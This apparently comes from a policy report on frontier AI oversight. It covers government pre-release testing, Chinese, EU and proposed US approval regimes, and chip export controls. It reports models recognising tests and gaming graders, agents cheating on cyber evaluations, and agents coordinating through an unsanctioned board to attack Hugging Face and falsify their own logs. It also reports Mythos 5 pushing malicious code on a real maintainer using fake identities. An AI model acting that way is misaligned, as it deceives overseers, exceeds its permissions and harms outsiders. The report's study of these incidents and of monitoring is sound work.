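Drawing on the work in 2025, OpenAI wrote that continuing collaboration can yield more than one-off evaluations before release do, and Anthropic wrote that deeper access helps testers find more sophisticated flaws. Testers who get only the public version can't easily tell whether a model is unable to do something or is refusing. If they know nothing about the design, they also lose time on searches that a document from the developer could have shortened. They may also raise false alarms because they don't know about a protection elsewhere in the system.

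Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview's alignment for 24 hours before letting staff use the model more widely as an agent, meaning a system that carries out long tasks with tools. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored internal use. Long tasks on a network had been hard to test in 24 hours. The institute argues that tests before deployment are still necessary, but that control should depend more on gradual release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation.

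A government window of up to 30 days allows much more than that, though testers also need time to check the fixes. After UK AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying the final version. The public therefore has to rely on OpenAI's claim that the last fix worked.

### Models that recognise a test

Testers try to disguise tests, because a model that recognises one may behave better than it would elsewhere, but disguising them is difficult. In April 2026, UK AISI described an experiment in which it placed an open-source agent, OpenClaw, inside a sealed test environment. Despite initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed part of the institute's research history.

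OpenAI reports that Astra sometimes reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it, and in some cases acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the test. Six days after release, the company expanded the system card's discussion of limitations, which now includes a warning that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

Models can also distort results by cheating. In July, UK AISI reported cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capability. A model that finds a shortcut to the answer may look more capable than it is, which is the opposite of the effect of sandbagging. Testers can therefore treat a success as a lower bound on a model's capability only if they have checked how the model achieved it. This requires reading transcripts, the records of what the model did and wrote, which can be very long and number in the thousands.

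### Later versions and open models

A developer can change a product soon after the test. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and by the end of the month had added to its system card two more models in the same family, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and Dots, a product made up of always-on agents that run on Astra. Testing a model for a few hours at a time may not reveal how it behaves when it runs continuously. Mythos Preview also went from one version to the next in about a month, roughly the length of the government's review window.

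Open-weight models reportedly fall outside the US framework. A government can still test them, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, because it can download the weights without anyone's permission and study them for as long as it likes. But this testing happens after release, so the government cannot ask for fixes beforehand, and nothing requires the developer to respond to the findings. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 resisted public jailbreaks fairly well, but this offers little protection once users remove the model's safeguards.

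UK AISI found that the hacking abilities of two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were similar to those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. UK AISI and CAISI also jointly tested Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models. If testers find a dangerous ability in a closed model, defenders may have about half a year before an open model can do something similar. Progress at the frontier has also accelerated. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, UK AISI estimated in November 2025 that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. It shortened that estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend.

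### The attack on Hugging Face

These limits all concern models being prepared for public release. In July 2026, a serious attack arose from a company's own testing and did not involve a release.

OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on an internal model that OpenAI calls highly persistent. The agents should have been isolated from one another. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them communicated through an unsanctioned message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

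The attack began with agents that had received impossible tasks by mistake and looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. It seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. Agents also investigated how to falsify the records of their own actions. The investigators found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, which makes such records less reliable for finding out what happened.

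Pre-release review could hardly have prevented this, because the order's 30-day window does not cover a model that a company uses only internally. Duties to report on internal use address the problem more directly, and California sued OpenAI over the attack in November, but reporting duties and lawsuits work differently from a test.

Outsiders' knowledge depends heavily on OpenAI's cooperation. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at the company's offices for six days and obtained about 1,300 transcripts. They accepted no payment, though OpenAI gave them roughly $400,000 worth of free access to its models. Their data lacked some of the relevant activity, and they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR says that, except where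 it notes otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions was lost. It also acknowledges that it made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future.

OpenAI has since introduced stricter isolation and now encrypts saved versions of its most capable models. Monitoring covers all internal work in which Astra uses tools, and it alerts staff who can stop a task. A model must also pass an alignment evaluation before OpenAI's own staff can use it. OpenAI paused noncompliant work until it met the new rules.

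### The incident at UK AISI

UK AISI had its own incident later that month, while comparing two simulated networks in 122 runs across seven models. The testers had turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and given the agents internet access, to match what a human attacker would have. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of the runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

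In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. Security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. The institute has found no harm from the incidents, but it admits that several came close to causing harm and that preventing it depended on people being vigilant.

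UK AISI accepted part of the blame. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task seem impossible within the rules, and the agents had no explicit instruction to leave outsiders alone. The institute had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier, weaker models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. These mistakes do not fully explain the behaviour, because Mythos 5 also behaved this way in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

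In October, UK AISI (2026) and Anthropic published separate investigations of Mythos 5's behaviour. UK AISI's researchers reconstructed the situation in a simulation and changed what the model knew. The attack rate did not fall when they told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test (The Indian Express, *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*). When asked directly, the model often agreed that an attack would do harm, then attacked anyway. In Anthropic's replays, which started from one point in the original transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*).

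Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were part of a simulation, but Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that its justifications for this were invalid. They saw similar results in models from other developers, and they advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. Good behaviour is also hard to interpret. Newer models attacked less in the replays. Anthropic and the institute disagree on whether improved training or awareness of the test explains the change, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

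On the day that UK AISI disclosed the incident, a second evaluator reported cases in which leading models had tried to compromise outside systems, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Anthropic had disclosed three other cases on 30 July, and by September it counted four. In all four, Anthropic says, an outside partner had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it.

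### New rules for testers

UK AISI paused its most dangerous cyber tests. It had resumed most of its work by 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Testers must now justify internet access instead of granting it by default, and live monitoring can flag or block actions outside the task. The institute also reassessed its test design after promising to check that agents can solve each task by the intended route. iTnews reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* that the institute scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour it might have missed.

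Anthropic had also paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models. It lifted the pause on 31 August, and ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* describes the new conditions. Testers must run tests in hardened environments without internet access, monitor them continuously and establish whether a task is impossible. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the company had intentionally turned off the cyber safeguards in all of these tests.

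Stricter isolation can make tests less realistic. A model tested without internet access may score lower than it would if a real attacker used it with access, and it may more easily detect that a sealed environment is a test. UK AISI hopes to keep its tests realistic through finer control over what an agent can reach, but it is too early to know how well this works.

In the United States, CAISI, the NSA and CISA issued ten practices on 16 October for incidents during training and testing. According to the National Law Review, they include expecting agents to frequently find and exploit configuration errors, keeping agents away from the systems that monitor them, and telling anyone whose systems the agents compromise. The practices are voluntary but will probably become a benchmark for reasonable conduct, according to the article. UK AISI, which says that risks now emerge earlier, during development,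 is also working with developers on technical practices. It does not seek to make any of them mandatory, according to its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026).

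## Laws and bills that make release depend on government review

The American and British testing bodies can tell a developer what they have found, but neither can block a release. China already makes the launch of a public AI service depend on a government decision. The European Union lets companies launch first, but can then demand access to a model and order it off the market. In 2026, members of the US Congress proposed several measures that would give government review legal force, and at least one would require approval before release.

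### China's registration of AI services

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to companies that offer the public in mainland China a service that generates text, images, audio or video. If the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing with the authorities. Regulators have read this broadly enough to include ordinary chatbots. A company that only uses a model internally is exempt.

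China officially calls the process "filing", but it works as approval because a company needs a registration number before it opens the service to the public. The company applies to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, which reviews the application and passes it to the national office. The company submits its security assessment, its terms of service, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Officials also test the model with their own questions. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that many of these questions concerned politics and President Xi Jinping, and that one company needed a second attempt and several months to pass. An app that only calls a registered model through an API goes through a simpler local procedure.

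TC260-003, a technical document of February 2024, set out the tests, and a national standard based on it followed in November 2025. Under the 2024 document, a company must have a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. It must test the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions. It may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of legitimate questions on topics such as Chinese history and culture, a limit meant to discourage companies from blocking every delicate subject.

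The list of risks begins with violations of "core socialist values", such as incitement to subvert state power, followed by discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of privacy and other rights, and inaccurate answers in sensitive services. The document also tells companies to pay attention to models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it sets no test for these. A registration number is therefore weak evidence that a model is free of the dangers that worry American and British testers.

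CAC had registered 302 services by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025, so an approval system can handle hundreds of products. But checking a chatbot's answers takes much less expertise than testing whether an agent can break into a company network. The duty also applies to the service, and probably does not prevent a Chinese company from publishing weights for users abroad. China has no general AI law. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, added an article that provides for more risk monitoring and safety supervision of AI but did not change the registration process.

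### The European Union's powers after launch

The EU's AI Act has its strictest rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must test the model, reduce the risks and secure it against theft, but does not need permission from the AI Office to launch it.

Article 91 of the Act allows the Commission to demand documents and information from a developer. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can do this itself or appoint independent experts, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. An alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists can prompt an evaluation. Under Article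 93, the Commission can then require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If a developer refuses access or ignores such a demand, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers have all applied since 2 August 2026, though developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. No order to restrict or withdraw a model appears to have become public in the first four months.

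Unlike an approval system, the EU system lets a new model stay on sale even if the AI Office never reviews it, whereas a service in China cannot open if CAC never finishes reviewing its application. An understaffed regulator therefore lets products through in Europe and delays them in China. The Commission's power to recall a model is also much less useful after an open-weight release.

### Four American proposals

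In practice, some American releases already depend on the government's agreement. On 26 June, two weeks after the export controls on Anthropic's models, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview for a small group of partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The broad launch came only after the administration gave what Axios described as a green light in July, according to the Center for American Progress. OpenAI could lawfully have refused, but no statute set out what the government was looking for or how long it might take. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that if Washington is going to switch models on and off, Congress has to provide meaningful standards and a defined process.

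Four proposals would make release depend on government review, in different ways. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three that members of Congress are sponsoring. Anthropic drafted the fourth and circulated it among lawmakers.

| Proposal | Who evaluates | What can stop a release | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Private verifiers with a federal licence | A Commerce Department order, after a finding of imminent catastrophic risk | July version barred new state duties on the same subjects; November revision keeps stricter state laws |
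| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Lack of approval | Keeps stricter state laws |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | A decision by the commerce secretary that the model is unacceptably dangerous | Keeps stricter state laws |
| Anthropic's draft | Private evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | A court's agreement that there is an imminent catastrophic risk | Overrides some state laws |

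The FRONTIER Act is the bill with the most public detail. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House on 23 July. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. Only "very large" developers would have to hire a verifier, meaning companies that had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years. A start-up that spent $20 billion on AI development but had little revenue would be exempt from this requirement. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lets the regulator raise these thresholds but not lower them, so Congress would have to act again if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power.

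The verifier could see unredacted records at any time and would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the commerce secretary. It could lose its licence if a model it had passed turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This gives verifiers a reason to be strict. But the standard they apply is loose, because a developer has done enough if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. For example, a model with expected benefits of $10 billion and a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage could pass, since the expected damage is $1 billion. No test can measure the benefits, and they may not go to the people at risk.

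A developer could release a model without waiting for the verifier. The government could intervene only if there was a present or impending risk that the model would contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk would have to involve help with weapons, unsupervised crimes or cyberattacks by the model, or its escape from control. The commerce secretary could then suspend the model's development, internal use or release. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and renewing it would require a new finding. The secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, and the developer could then challenge it in the federal courts in Washington. The penalty for defying an order could reach $10 million per violation per day. Federal bodies would have no other way to restrict a frontier model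 on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This would probably prevent the government from using export controls for that purpose again, although an administration might give a different reason for using them.

Anthropic's draft has almost the same damage threshold but makes it harder for the government to act. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), which summarises Politico's account of the leaked text, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. AI companies could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The government would have to convince a court before it could block a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that this requirement could make a dangerous model harder to stop than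 it is today. An Anthropic spokesperson defended the proposals as sensible. After the backlash, the company promised to revise the part on state laws because the wording was "not precise enough", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since proposed broader requirements in an outline published on 30 November. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, the outline includes risk assessments before training and internal use, and independent tests backed by a government power to block. It also suggests that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. Unlike the window in the June order, this wait would cover internal deployment.

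Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford describe it as a full licensing system that would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. Developers would need approval before releasing a model, whereas under the other proposals the government has to find a reason to stop one.

The SAFE AI Act is still a draft. Two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Government staff would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use and before release. The models would have to meet government safety standards. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three congressional proposals, partly because CAISI could make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and keep a specified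 level of human oversight. These powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The draft would also make developers liable for some unintended actions of their models.

The SAFE AI Act's emergency power to halt a model would apply almost immediately, but most of the Act would not take effect for 18 months. If cyber capabilities keep doubling every 4.7 months, the rate UK AISI estimated in February, they will double almost four times in that period. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Beyer says the sponsors still want comments from experts, so the dates and powers may change.

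### Other bills and the prospects in Congress

Some narrower bills would leave less to a new regulator. Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would require the NSA to review a model before release, with full access to it, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. The agency would have 30 days and could extend the review once by another 30. Unlike the June order, the bill covers chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as hacking.

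Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Lieu introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, but it might not have covered that attack, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill applies only to systems that a company offers to others, and only to incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

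A proposal from Pramila Jayapal goes furthest. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress to operate, and that high-risk systems would need separate approval before release. Jayapal has published the proposal as a framework but has not yet introduced a bill.

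Lawmakers disagree about whether federal law should override state AI laws, as well as about safety. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft in September combined a power to block unsafe models with an override of state AI laws. Trahan's November revision of the FRONTIER Act took the opposite position on state law, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. Technology companies want a single national rulebook, and their trade group CCIA estimates that one would bring the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly in tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions.

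Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. President Trump opposes most measures that could hold the industry back, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Democrats would need the votes of up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto, so a strict approval system looks unlikely to become law soon without his consent.

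### Arguments over approval

Medicines are the usual model for approval. A company cannot sell a new drug until a regulator has reviewed its trials and agreed that the benefits outweigh the risks. The company has to supply the evidence, and the drug stays off the market while there is serious doubt. *Safe before sale* (2023), written by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop for the Ada Lovelace Institute, recommended a similar system for the most capable general-purpose models, with checks during development and after release as well. OpenAI publicly advocated licensing in the same period. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points to signs of consensus today around a milder requirement that developers adopt and publish safety frameworks.

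Supporters of approval want a bad test result to have consequences. The June order attaches none, whereas an approval system would require the developer to fix a serious problem before release. But developers may become more guarded under such a system. A company that expects the same testers to decide on its launch has a reason to volunteer less about the weaknesses of its safeguards than Anthropic did in 2025. Even a law that compels the company to hand over documents can hardly make its engineers point out where to look. One remedy would be to separate the staff who help companies find flaws from the officials who decide on release, though this would duplicate some work.

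Requiring approval would also apply the same rules to every developer. Schiff argues that voluntary safeguards won't last because there is "too much profit motive, too much of a collective action problem," according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. A company that waits for tests loses customers to one that does not, so even a company that wants to be careful benefits when its rivals must follow the same rule. But an American law would do little to restrain a Chinese company that publishes its model weights.

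The hardest objection to answer is that nobody can yet measure AI risk as well as a clinical trial measures the effects of a drug. *An FDA for AI?* (2024), by Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell, finds that the comparison with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) fits poorly in several respects: the product is difficult to define, some possible harms are too uncertain to give probabilities, and many parties besides the developer shape how people use a model. A drug trial tests a fixed substance at a known dose for a particular illness, whereas a frontier model has no single purpose and its developer may change it a month after testing. Tests can also miss an ability, so an approval could give the public false confidence.

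Supporters can reply that weak tests are also a reason not to release a model to everyone at once. Both sides agree that the evidence is poor but differ on who should bear the risk until it improves. A regulator could also approve a gradual release, which depends less on any single test but works only for models that stay on the developer's servers.

Delay would be harmful under any approval system and much worse with a weak regulator. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a review requirement is effective only if CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release, which is doubtful on its present budget. The institute adds that because there are only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, so a well-funded agency might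 keep up. A deadline would also help, but Congress would have to decide whether a developer may release its model if the agency misses the deadline. Allowing release would defeat the purpose of the review, while forbidding it would let an understaffed agency block models indefinitely.

Even a review that finishes on time shortens a leading company's lead. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites an estimate by Mozilla that open-weight models are now just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. A 60-day review, the maximum in Gottheimer's bill, would use up about half of that lead. Defenders would also lose time if they could not use the model to repair their systems during the review, though early access for trusted partners would reduce this delay.

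The same article reports a suspicion that the leading companies want regulation because it would protect them from cheaper rivals. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, believes that many of their safety concerns are genuine but that commercial considerations are also a major factor. A company with billions in revenue can afford lawyers and months of testing more easily than a new competitor. High thresholds like those in the FRONTIER Act spare small companies these costs, but they also let a small company with a dangerous model escape verification. A threshold based on measured capabilities would be more accurate, but applying it would require testing each model first.

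Approval would also let officials favour some companies over others. The Center for American Progress imagines a president holding back one company's model while clearing one from a competitor his family has invested in, or giving one political party early access before an election. The present arrangement offers little protection against such abuses because its rules are secret. The think tank accepts that the executive may need a temporary power to restrict a model, but wants it paired with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Judicial review would help most when officials refuse approval, because the rejected company has a strong reason to sue. If officials approve a dangerous model from a company they favour, there may be nobody with both the evidence and the legal standing to challenge the decision.

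## Export controls on chips

An American approval law would not bind a developer in Beijing, but that developer still needs chips. American companies design most of the best ones, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted their sale to China. BIS, the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, justifies them mainly by the military uses of AI. The controls are also aimed at China's whole AI industry. The December 2024 rules, for example, were meant to delay China's development of advanced AI, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security BIS Issues Concurrent Rules*.

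### From performance threshold to penalty

BIS rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, which researchers often use as a unit of computing power, has a TPP of about 15,800, based on a conversion in Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025). A chip with a TPP above the threshold goes on the control list. The controls also apply to chips that foreign factories make with American technology, including processors from Taiwan.

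Anyone who wants to send a listed chip to a restricted country must apply to BIS for a licence. The State, Defense and Energy departments also review applications, according to S&P Global (2026). Under a "presumption of denial", the reviewers refuse the licence unless the applicant can persuade them otherwise. Under case-by-case review, they weigh the chip, buyer and use. BIS also keeps a blacklist, the Entity List, of organisations that need a licence even for many goods that other buyers can get without one.

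A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* points out that export law treats wilful avoidance as knowledge, so sellers cannot protect themselves by asking no questions.

A chipmaker that knows the threshold can design a product to stay below it. Nvidia made the H800 for China after the first rules, and the H20 after BIS tightened them in October 2023. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that China imported almost $18 billion of H20s, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, before the US began to require a licence for them in April 2025.

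### Four years of changing rules

The rules have tightened at some points and loosened at others. In December 2024, BIS extended them to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and added 140 organisations to the Entity List, according to *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024). A month later, the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing requirements worldwide and covered some model weights. It would have capped countries such as Switzerland and Saudi Arabia at roughly 50,000 H100s each for 2025 to 2027. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

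The Trump administration lifted the restrictions on exporting Nvidia's H20 chip to China in July 2025, but China then restricted imports of the chip. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip, if the US government received 25% of the revenue.

### What China can buy in December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put that decision into effect on 15 January. It applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, including the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The bureau's newer rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), has applied to sales outside China since 19 November.

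| Chips | US rule | Situation in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin generations | Presumption of denial | No legal sales to China, but smugglers have brought in Blackwell chips |
| H200, MI325X and weaker listed chips | Case-by-case review | Many licences, few confirmed deliveries; Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| Listed chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Licence required, with an exemption for American-owned buyers | Too new to judge |
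| Listed chips in data centres abroad that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies | Licence required | Existing operators have 90 days to get one |

A seller that wants an H200 sale considered case by case must certify that the sale will not delay any American order or use up factory capacity that American customers need. Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the seller must list remote users from China and several other countries. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, so the chips pass through the United States, where they face a 25% tariff.

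The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) made the licence records public in November. Companies had asked to send 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* dates the approvals to the six months up to May and reports that 272,000 of the chips were for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD. All four are now on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military. Only Tencent was on it when BIS approved the sales, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*.

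An export licence does not guarantee that a chip reaches China. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October, then said in November, without giving a reason, that it was no longer shipping them. China also limits imports of the H200, and about 600,000 of the chips were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's revenue, because $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips is about $4,000 each, and the H200 sells for tens of thousands. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the sales or the number is too high.

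### Who checks the buyers

The New York Times found an empty building at the address of one approved buyer, New Matrix, in an industrial park near Beijing. The company's owners have ties to a private equity firm under US restrictions, according to Cybernews' *An empty building in China just got approved to buy Nvidia chips*. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* reports that a blacklisted Chinese university with close military ties bought H200s in October.

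The same article cites the House committee's summary of testimony by Nvidia's top lawyer. According to the summary, the Commerce Department showed Nvidia its planned conditions for the sales, Nvidia asked Alibaba and ByteDance for comments, and the lawyer passed these on to American officials. It is unclear whether the department changed anything as a result. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people, that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, also pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

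BIS has asked Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. That is far more than CAISI's $10 million a year, though BIS has to enforce controls on many goods besides chips. S&P Global reported in July 2026 that BIS had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025, its longest gap since 2008. A lack of money alone cannot explain the gap, because BIS added 140 organisations in a single round in 2024. The owners of a listed company can set up a new one under another name, so a list that stays the same for months is easy to evade. At the July hearing, a Republican member asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies instead of paying for more enforcement.

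### Smuggled chips

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Supermicro. The prosecutors allege that a company in South-East Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers and that at least $510 million worth went on to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. The defendants allegedly used dummy servers and swapped identification labels to deceive inspectors.

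Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's computing power for AI. It used two methods. First, it added up allegations from indictments and news reports, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted this total for false claims and chips that never reached China, then scaled it up on the assumption that investigators had detected about a quarter of the trade, which gave about 530,000. Second, it estimated the number of dealers in China and how much each sold, which gave about 700,000.

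The two results support each other less than they seem to, because some of the same cases went into both. The detection rate is also largely a guess, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, so Epoch AI's estimate has a wide 90% range, from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Other estimates differ widely. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimates that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 alone, or 10% of the computing power for training that China acquired that year, with a range of 1% to 40%. The research firm SemiAnalysis believes that restricted Nvidia hardware drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts has reached China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* converts this to as many as 1.5 million chips, but SemiAnalysis has not published a count. Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket" and says that recent court cases involved less than half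 of one percent of its controlled products (Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*), but this compares only known cases with its worldwide sales. Epoch AI's much larger estimate is still only about 3% of the world's AI computing power, but that amount matters a great deal to China, which has far less computing power.

Trade statistics provide a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to a summary in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive, acknowledged in testimony to Congress on 1 December 2026 that some of Nvidia's chips had ended up in China, but maintained that the company had obeyed the law.

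Congress is considering a Chip Security Act, which would make chipmakers track the location of advanced processors, and an AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress block export licences. The day before Huang testified, Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its own tracking technology (The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*). Tracking could show that a server had been moved from Malaysia to Shenzhen, but it would not detect a customer in China using a Malaysian server remotely.

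### Rented chips

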